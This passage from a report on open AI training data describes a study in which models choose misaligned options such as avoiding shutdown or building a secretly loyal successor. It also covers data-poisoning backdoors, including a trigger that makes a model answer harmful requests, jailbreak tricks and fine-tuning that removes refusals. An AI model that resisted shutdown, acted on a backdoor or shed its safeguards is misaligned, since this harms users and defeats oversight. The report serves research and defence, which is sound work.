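Skrenta had answered similar complaints seven months earlier, after *The Atlantic* accused Common Crawl of misleading publishers. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), he denied that the crawler goes behind paywalls and wrote that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves its pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its search tools.

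That falls well short of deletion, because anyone who downloads the full archive files still gets the hidden pages. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that *New York Times* articles were still available, although Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. Danish publishers asked for removal in July 2024, and PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that the removal was about half done in December 2024.

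Common Crawl could in principle publish new versions of the files without the disputed pages, but reprocessing petabytes of data would be expensive for such a small organisation, and researchers could no longer check earlier results against the same files. Even if Common Crawl deleted the pages completely, copies would remain in FineWeb, Dolma and private collections. Since September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) has published a list of the legal opt-out requests it receives, so that users of the archive can choose to respect them.

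The publishers have a strong complaint that Common Crawl did not do what they understood it to have promised. But deleting their pages would harm researchers who use the archive for work unrelated to AI more than it would limit the largest AI companies, which can run their own crawlers and may already hold copies.

### AI-written text in open archives

AI also makes it easy to add text to open sources, and somebody has to check that text. Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT within a week of ChatGPT's release, because they were often wrong but looked plausible, and volunteers could not keep up with them.

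The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal review, has a similar problem. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv announced a limit of two papers per person per month, starting in October. It called the limit a stopgap in response to AI and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". *Times Higher Education* reported in November that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152.

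AI also helps scientists write up good work faster, so the growth in submissions doesn't show how much poor work the archive receives. But the number of capable moderators has not doubled. The limit saves them time, but it also turns away a productive scientist's third paper of the month. This makes the archive a little less open to contributors, though anyone can still read it.

Nobody can measure the share of AI-written text exactly, because AI detectors make mistakes. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) allowed for this by setting its detectors to flag only 1% of articles written before the release of GPT-3.5. The same detectors flagged more than 5% of the new English articles created in August 2024. Many of the flagged articles were poorly sourced or promoted a business or a point of view.

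Developers can limit the harm to training by filtering their data and keeping older human text, but research on how people write is more vulnerable. Robyn Speer maintained wordfreq, an open dataset of word frequencies in more than 40 languages, with data through 2021. In 2024 she stopped updating it, explaining that AI-written pages had made the web unreliable as a record of human language. Twitter and Reddit, her sources of conversational writing, had also ended free access to their data.

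## How does open training data help people check and correct models?

Anyone can test a model by asking it questions, but the answers seldom reveal why it behaves as it does. If the training data is open, outsiders can search it for harmful material, find documents that contain the same words as a sentence the model wrote, and retrain the model on altered data to test what caused a behaviour.

Researchers have done all of this with open corpora, but mostly on models far smaller than the leading ones, whose developers disclose little about their data. Openness has also helped harmful material spread. Links to child abuse images were in a popular open dataset for more than a year before anyone reported them.

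### Why the weights are not enough

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it and study its internal calculations, but the weights don't include a list of the documents it was trained on. Outsiders can test for a particular passage by prompting the model to recite it, as OpenAI did when it checked rival models for leaked test answers. If the model recites the passage, it was probably in the training data, but a failure doesn't rule that out, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

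Researchers also cannot determine from the weights why a model learned something. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that a model memorised either because it is simple or because it appeared many times in training. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how often the sentence appeared, and ideally to control that number.

Few makers of open-weight models publish enough for people to check and correct their models this way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the 16 notable open releases it covers came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

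### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The non-profit LAION drew the links from Common Crawl and released the list in 2022, after filtering it for illegal material. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began investigating a public dataset in September 2023. Another researcher had tipped him off after seeing keywords in it that suggested it might contain child sexual abuse material, Fortune (2023) reports. The team relied mainly on software that reduces each image to a short code, or hash, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Investigators can compare these hashes with the hashes of known abuse images without looking at the pictures. The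 team found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023).

Fortune reports that anti-abuse researchers had thought image generators could produce abuse images only by combining what they learned from adult pornography and from harmless photos of children. The discovery corrected that belief by showing that abuse images were in the training data too. Someone with only Stable Diffusion's weights would have struggled to show this.

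LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later (LAION, 2024). Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse material. LAION already had hashes for the images in its dataset, so it could compare the two sets without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, more than half of which were probably dead by then. The removed links made up about four in every ten million entries, so someone checking a million entries at random would probably find none.

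LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters had marked as suspicious. Anyone with an old copy can delete every entry missing from the new version. Nearly all the removed entries are harmless, so comparing the two versions does not reveal which few led to abuse images. The new version is a little less open, since users must state their affiliation and agree to conditions before they can download it.

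Without open access, the researcher who raised the alarm could not have seen the keywords, and Thiel could not have checked the list. But openness also made the problem harder to fix. The Stanford Internet Observatory points out that cleaning an open dataset, or stopping people from distributing it, is difficult when no central authority hosts the data. Models trained on the original list also stayed in circulation. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an old version of Stable Diffusion remained easy to download until August 2024, when the company Runway removed it.

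Making data open also does not guarantee that anyone will check it. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training programs that detect nudity, was available for researchers to download from June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced only in 2025, in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, that nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected to show abuse or other harmful treatment of minors. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset, or used a program trained on it.

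Closed datasets contain child sexual abuse material too. In 2025, Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data it had gathered for training, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon removed the items before training and says many were false alarms because it had set its detector to be over-cautious. But it could not say where the material came from, so the US clearinghouse for such reports could not act on them.

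The secrecy also misled the public. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society calculates that Amazon sent at least 78% of the reports that companies labelled as related to generative AI in the first half of 2025. None of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image, although a newspaper headline had described a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

LAION-5B is therefore a good argument both for letting outsiders check training data and for checking it before release. Child protection organisations already had hash lists in 2022, and LAION could have asked to use them.

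### Tracing an answer to the training data

OLMoTrace, a free tool from Ai2, shows which parts of an OLMo model's answer appear word for word in its training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in a few seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

The speed comes from an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. As in a dictionary, entries that begin with the same words are next to each other, so a search can discard half of the remaining list at each step. Narrowing 4.6 trillion positions down to one takes about 42 steps.

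OLMoTrace then works as follows:

1. Starting from each word of the answer, it finds the longest run of text that also appears in the training data. It drops any run that lies inside a longer one, and it does not let runs break up words or continue past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps only the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. For each run, it fetches up to ten documents that contain it.
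4. It merges overlapping runs, and merges extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the user's question and the whole answer.

The tool measures how distinctive a run is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Five tokens that each make up a thousandth of the corpus give 10⁻¹⁵. Three that each make up a millionth give 10⁻¹⁸, which is lower, so the tool chooses the shorter run. Liu and colleagues found that choosing the longest runs instead led to less relevant documents.

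In one example, OLMo states that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". A user can click on the sentence, read a web page that contains it and see the page's address. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example about the singer Celine Dion, in which one match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

Many biographies could include those words, so a match does not prove a particular document caused the model to write them. The model may have learned the fact from hundreds of pages that put it differently, and might have written the same sentence without the matching page. A match also does not prove the sentence is true, because the page may be wrong. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes or supporting evidence.

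A missing match also proves little, because OLMoTrace misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code after renaming the variables and other named parts. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name interrupted the match.

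### Retraining with one thing changed

Researchers can test whether some text causes a behaviour by changing the text and training the model again. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without repeating all of pretraining. Researchers choose questions on which the model shows the behaviour, find documents that seem relevant in one stretch of the training data, and edit them. They then retrain the model on only that stretch, starting from a copy saved just before it.

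A model may have learned the capital of France from documents that mention both "Paris" and "France". To test this, researchers can edit those documents so that the two names no longer appear together, retrain the model, and see whether it still answers correctly. Nadkarni and colleagues also studied gender bias by swapping the pronouns in documents that mention certain professions. Their results support a link between which words appear together and what models learn, but the usual ways of finding relevant documents did not fully explain the models' knowledge or biases.

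Wei and colleagues used the same principle to study memorisation, which matters because a model can repeat private details or copyrighted passages. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens from DataComp-LM's open corpus. For each combination, they trained one model on the ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus with book passages, biographies and test questions added. The researchers decided at random how many copies of each item to add, from none to 256. They also searched the corpus for documents that already contained the items and removed 7,540 of them, so they knew how many copies each model had been trained on.

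Memorisation depended on how often an item appeared relative to the size of the corpus. A model was more likely to memorise a password that appeared once in the smaller corpus than one that appeared once in the larger. In further runs with the smaller models, Wei and colleagues added the items at different stages of training and found that models could forget items that appeared only early on. A developer who cannot remove all sensitive text can therefore reduce the risk by training on more non-sensitive text and putting the sensitive text near the start.

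Such experiments can be run on a very small corpus. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used one and added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. Bias normally grew steadily during training, but the added sentences prevented this. Duplicating the same number of random sentences instead reduced bias only a little, so most of the effect came from balancing the text, not from repeating it.

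### Does text about misbehaving AI make AI misbehave?

The web contains many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Some researchers worry that a model trained on them will learn to expect such behaviour from an AI and act that way itself. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, mostly from DataComp-LM's corpus.

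The researchers trained one model on the ordinary text. For another, they removed most documents that discussed AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations. They then asked each model what it would do as an AI assistant in thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable option and one misaligned option, such as avoiding being shut down or building a successor secretly loyal to the model.

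The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second set.

| Training text | Questions with related documents | Questions without related documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
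| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing discussion of AI, and the benefit extended to situations that the documents did not cover. It also lasted through post-training. When the researchers told the post-trained models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

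The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them raised the share of misaligned answers by only six percentage points, and only on related questions. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already seen clear examples of it.

The models also only chose between two written options, so the experiment does not show what they would do as agents. Training each type of model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, too long for the researchers to repeat the runs and measure chance variation. The good examples lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four points. Tice and colleagues published their models, synthetic documents and filtered corpora, so others can repeat the work. Researchers have used the same kind of experiment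 to test the effect of removing hazardous material, such as text on biological weapons, before training.

### Preferences, conversations and incidents

Developers also share data made for safety work. In 2022, Anthropic released about 170,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic later analysed 15,000 of these and found that people tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user's views. This helps explain why models trained on such preferences often flatter their users. Anyone can check the finding against the same data.

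WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each contain about a million real conversations with chatbots. Researchers at Ai2 and the University of Washington searched them for tricks people use to get around a model's safety rules, and sorted the tricks into 5,700 groups. They used the tricks to build WildJailbreak, an open set of 262,000 examples for training models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Tice and colleagues used WildJailbreak and two other open safety datasets in their post-training.

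These datasets mostly cover people who misuse AI and contain much less about AI systems that deceive their developers. Tice and colleagues suspect this is why post-training made their best model slightly worse on their own questions. They call for open datasets about the most dangerous kinds of misalignment.

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI, including the cases of LAION-5B and NudeNet. Researchers use it to classify what goes wrong and to find cases to study. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented incidents are increasing, but a count of news reports also rises when more people use AI or more journalists write about it. The database is therefore better evidence of the kinds of harm that can occur than of their frequency.

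### How much do developers disclose?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they publish. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Many of the questions were stricter in 2025, so the fall does not measure a change in secrecy alone. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that participation also fell, with 30% of the companies approached agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

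Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The table shows what share of the questions some of these companies answered adequately. "Sources" covers how a company obtained its data, and "contents" covers the data's size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can see it or rebuild it.

| Company | Sources | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
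| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released the weights of the models in question. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to report progress.

Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, since a list of sources could help someone to sue. In 2023, OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld details of how it had built GPT-4's training dataset. Developers also train on licensed text and users' conversations, which they may have no right to publish. These are weaker reasons for withholding basic facts, such as a dataset's size or languages. IBM's perfect score shows that a company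 can disclose much more, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and its models are not among the most advanced.

California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such summaries will not make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasoning behind the datasets stay hidden. Nobody could have used a summary to find 2,236 links among 5.8 billion, either.

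### Could confidential audits do the same work?

A developer could show its training data to independent auditors who promise to keep it secret, instead of publishing it. This would avoid spreading harmful material, and auditors could check licensed text and private conversations that no open dataset can include. They could also examine the data behind the most capable models, whereas the retraining experiments on open corpora have used models with at most a few billion parameters.

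Auditors could run most of the same checks. Google and OpenAI already scan their training data for child abuse images. The US clearinghouse said that companies other than Amazon sent few reports but gave enough detail for the police to act. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace would work on any model whose provider has the full training data. A developer could also run a retraining experiment its auditors designed, if it were willing to use the computing power.

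But auditors mostly look for what their contract specifies. The investigation of LAION-5B, by contrast, began with a researcher nobody had appointed to check it. Other scientists cannot repeat a confidential analysis, so they have to trust the auditors, whom the developer may have chosen and paid. And no auditor could have traced Amazon's material if, as the company says, it never had details of where the data came from.

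Audits are therefore a reasonable substitute for publishing a corpus when the question is known in advance, such as whether the corpus contains images on a hash list, but a poor one for research into questions nobody has thought to ask yet. Open corpora can improve audits, because researchers who study them learn what auditors should check. For instance, Wei and colleagues' results suggest that an auditor concerned about privacy should count how often personal details recur and compare that count with the size of the corpus.

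## What dangers does open data create?

Open data creates four main dangers. Attackers can plant text that developers later train on, models can learn dangerous knowledge, private details can reach anyone who downloads a corpus, and better public data helps more people build powerful AI.

The case for restricting access is strongest for small, specialised datasets, such as new laboratory measurements of dangerous viruses. It is weak for general web text, because large companies can collect that themselves even if nobody publishes a corpus.

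### Poisoned training data

Anyone can write on the open web, and developers train models on billions of pages they have not read. Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in such pages to make models or agents misbehave. Some attackers try to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Standard tests can miss backdoors because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

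Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it, which would make large models harder to attack. A typical earlier experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They randomly scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. The documents linked a trigger phrase to gibberish, so a successful attack would make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

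In these experiments, 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were always too few. The table shows how small a share of the training data the 250 documents were.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

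The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled text, and perplexity rose by more than 200 in all the poisoned models.

Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones, even when the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. Projects that accept post-training examples from strangers therefore cannot rely on a large dataset for protection.

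Souly and colleagues did not test in their study whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic's account of the work also notes that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish. The team also put the documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get them into a crawl and past the developer's filters, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle.

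In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned pretraining data could make an agent take a harmful action even after clean post-training. This happened more often in larger models, though the largest they tested had only 4 billion parameters. Their strongest results needed over 200 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents in the earlier work contained.

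Some people are already trying to poison models. In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed faulty code to AI crawlers. Nobody knows how many owners will take part or how easily AI companies can filter the code out, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group on data poisoning with 46,000 followers. It also reports that people spreading false stories once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages the system has just looked up, so a false post can introduce errors without entering any training data.

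### Defences against poisoning

Filtering makes poisoning harder but cannot rule it out. Suppose an attacker gets 1,000 poisoned pages into a crawl and a filter catches 90% of them. The remaining 100 would have been too few to work in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But if the attacker plants 2,500 pages, 250 get through, which would have been enough. Filters also work best against text that looks odd, and an attacker can write poisoned text that reads like an ordinary document.

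Developers can also favour sources with a known provenance, though even a carefully edited source like Wikipedia can pass on bad edits. Volunteers soon reverse most of them, but a copy made before then still contains them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that developers use (cited in Souly and colleagues). A developer could reduce this risk by accepting only edits that have stood for some time.

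After training, a developer can search the model for backdoors or train it further on clean text, which slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. If the model will run as an agent, the developer can make it ask permission before risky actions. This helps even when nobody has found the poisoned data. Stores of shared lessons for agents, such as cq, need their own safeguards.

Anthropic judges data poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. The defender has this advantage only if somebody inspects them, and an open corpus lets many more people try. But publishing the corpus and its filters also lets attackers see what the filters miss, and a single flaw can spread to every model trained on the same files. Keeping the corpus secret would not remove the danger of poisoning, since a private copy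 of the web contains the same planted pages.

### Filtering out biological threats

Some accurate text is dangerous too. A company that runs its own model can block harmful requests, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it to stop refusing. Most earlier safeguards failed within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) therefore tested whether developers could stop a model from learning dangerous facts in the first place.

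The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, mostly from DataComp-LM's corpus. They filtered the data with a program that looked for terms from a long list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents passed immediately. In the strictest version, they removed all the others. In a milder version, they ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it labeled harmless, which roughly halved the number removed at that stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

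The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% on the original test just by choosing the longest of four answers, so they removed questions that models could guess from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

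The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. Standard tests may still miss some of what the models lost, because the strict filter removed about one document in twelve and many of those must have contained useful science.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 24,000 scientific documents. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. The researchers admit that this is not much training. It took about 17 hours on two high-end AI chips, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run many more.

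O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be hard for an attacker to get. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This protection depends on nobody publishing such a collection, so they released their models but withheld the documents their filter had removed.

Filtering also fails if the model can look the material up. When the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models used it well. A different safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, prevented this, but fine-tuning quickly undid it. No combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

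A model trained without dangerous material can still use that material when someone supplies it. This may weaken the protection less than it seems to, because someone who can find the right passage for the model can also read it. If the model stays on a company's servers, the company could even make use of this weakness by connecting the model to a restricted library only when a trusted biologist is using it.

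Filtering training data seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. They suspect that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests from almost anywhere.

### Why Moonshot's cuts removed less

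The Chinese company Moonshot applied the same idea to a far larger model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved far more tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

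Moonshot's cuts had much less effect than the biology filter, which left models guessing at random on one version of the test. One likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on general programming skill. A model that can find and repair a fault in a program has much of the skill it needs to exploit one, and Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be excellent at programming. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a percentage point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

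Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so its filtering may not have covered what K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training. The tests differ too, because one measures factual knowledge and the other measures whether a model can complete a practical task.

One company's restraint also does little if an attacker can use another company's model. In Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, higher than K3.1 Pro. Filtering is still worthwhile because a developer has to decide what an open model should know before releasing it. As Constantin notes, nobody can recall the model after people have downloaded it.

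### Who should get data on dangerous viruses?

Biologists train AI models on genetic sequences instead of text. One of them, Evo 2, learned from DNA across all the main branches of life. Its developers, led by the Arc Institute in California, planned to release the model openly, so they left out viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on sequences from viruses that infect humans, and its predictions about such viruses improved.

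That result indicates that leaving out the data limited what the model could do. But this safeguard was weak, because the sequences were still public and anyone with the right skills could add them back.

Several biosecurity researchers therefore want to restrict the data itself. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much each type would help a model gain dangerous abilities. Higher levels would have tighter restrictions.

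Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue for such levels in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. They want to restrict only a narrow set of pathogen data and keep almost everything else open, because open access has generally served science and society well. They also want governments to reassess the restrictions regularly.

Developers currently have to guess which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data poses a meaningful risk. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to have access to such data but objects to posting it where "no one can track who downloads it".

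A complementary approach is to restrict access to the models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes levels of access based on a tool's risk and whether its user has a legitimate purpose. This would work for a tool that runs on its maker's servers, since the maker can monitor its use. It cannot help once the model's weights are public, which is one reason to restrict data as well.

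Scientists' strongest objection is that access controls could slow the response to an emergency. Chinese researchers published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna settled its vaccine design within days. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia scientist who finds the proposals compelling, asks how the data levels would have worked in those first weeks. Much of the most urgent data about a new virus is the kind the controls are meant to cover. An exemption for outbreaks would help, but only if somebody could grant it within hours and researchers everywhere could use it.

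Restrictions on pathogen data could also discourage useful research in ordinary times, as with Celera's gene data, especially in small or poor institutions that struggle to prove they qualify for access. The harm would be smaller if the rules covered little data and stated exactly what each access level allowed.

*Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) summarises a report from the US National Academies, which found few high-quality, well-organised biological datasets outside areas such as protein sequences and structures. According to the report, new data is the leading indicator of what biological models will soon be able to do. A government could therefore watch for new datasets and decide on access before anyone publishes them. This is much more practical than trying to withdraw datasets that are already public, and reviewers would have few cases to judge.

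### Personal details in open corpora

People put personal information online for a particular purpose. A job seeker posts a CV for employers, and a club lists its secretary's phone number for members. A crawler copies both into a dataset that strangers can search for any purpose.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions. The researchers found identity documents, bank cards and job applications in a sample of about 0.1% of the collection. CommonPool's makers had used software to blur faces, but the researchers estimated that it missed about 102 million faces.

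Removing personal information from text is also difficult. The FineWeb dataset replaces email addresses and public IP addresses, which follow fixed patterns. It leaves phone numbers in place because the software used to detect them flagged too many other numbers by mistake. No simple pattern can identify a sentence that reveals someone's illness.

Wei and colleagues found that models are less likely to memorise rare items, but anyone who downloads the corpus can search for a name and find it even if only one page mentions it. Publishing the data can therefore expose people more than publishing a model trained on it.

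*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* criticises the gap left by privacy laws that exempt publicly available information. A photograph that a few hundred people could find on an obscure page becomes much easier to use or misuse in a dataset with millions of similar ones. People who posted such photographs before AI companies began collecting them could not have considered this use.

Publishers who release a dataset by mistake cannot take it back once others have copied it. In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for research, with a number in place of each name. *The New York Times* soon identified one woman from her searches. AOL withdrew the file within days, but people had already copied it, and copies still circulate.

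A publisher of training data can delete a record from its own server and ask everyone who downloaded the file to do the same. If 10,000 people have downloaded it and 99% of them comply, 100 copies remain, and anyone who has one can share it again. Models already trained on the file also stay in circulation, as with LAION-5B.

When a company keeps its data private, personal details spread less widely. The company can also delete a person's record everywhere it is stored, although outsiders have to trust that it has done so. It may hold far more sensitive material, such as users' conversations, and keeping that material private doesn't guarantee that the company uses it well.

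The best protection is to search for personal details before publication and to release sensitive data, such as medical records, only to approved researchers. Publishers can also issue corrected versions, as LAION did, so that careful users can update their copies.

### Does open data spread dangerous capability?

Even harmless data can worry people who think AI is advancing too quickly, because better public datasets help everyone build stronger models. Some researchers have suggested that governments could slow or steer the most advanced AI by controlling access to data.

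Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur made an early version of this case in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (2024). They listed 15 possible measures, including hidden markers that reveal when someone has trained on a dataset without permission, better security for valuable datasets, and a requirement that data sellers check who their customers are. They also acknowledged that data is hard to control because it is non-rival, easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise.

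*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) objects to rules that apply only to the models trained with the most computing power. A small model trained on the right specialised data can be more dangerous in one field than a huge general one. The omission of viruses from Evo 2's training data and the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues support this point, because in both cases changing the data changed a specific ability without changing the model's size.

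*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that the computing power needed to train a frontier model is easier to control than data because, unlike data, it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Only a few manufacturers make advanced chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But a government that monitors only chips can learn that a company has trained a model without learning what data the company used, so the paper recommends controlling both computing power and data.

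Better open data also weakens fixed limits on the computing power used for training. Patel and Han measured a twelvefold saving in computing power from better corpora, though only on very small models. If the same saving held for the largest models, a developer could match an older 10²⁶-operation run with about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and a rule that covered only runs above 10²⁶ would not apply to the new run.

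Withdrawing general web corpora would be a poor way to slow frontier AI, because the largest companies could manage without them. Universities, small companies and outside safety researchers would lose far more, so the leading companies would keep their advantage.

The main political argument for openness is that it limits the concentration of power. If only a few companies can train capable models, they gain power over everyone who depends on them, and secrecy makes their decisions harder to challenge. O'Brien and colleagues count "the deconcentration of power" among the benefits of open models, even though they study how people could misuse them. Open data on its own spreads power only modestly, because training remains expensive.

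The risk of concentrated power is a weaker argument for opening data that teaches a particular dangerous skill. To compete with a large AI company, few groups need detailed measurements of how changes to a virus affect its spread, and a single misuse could do enormous harm. Such data is also easier to control than web text because few laboratories produce it and each new dataset is expensive to make.

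Some post-training data may be similar. Developers buy specialised tasks from a limited number of suppliers, and tasks that train models to break into computer systems could help attackers as well as defenders. Hausenloy and colleagues propose requiring data sellers in general to check who their buyers are. Applying that requirement to suppliers of such tasks would affect far fewer people than closing a public archive of web pages.

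## Who should decide what goes into an open dataset and on what terms?

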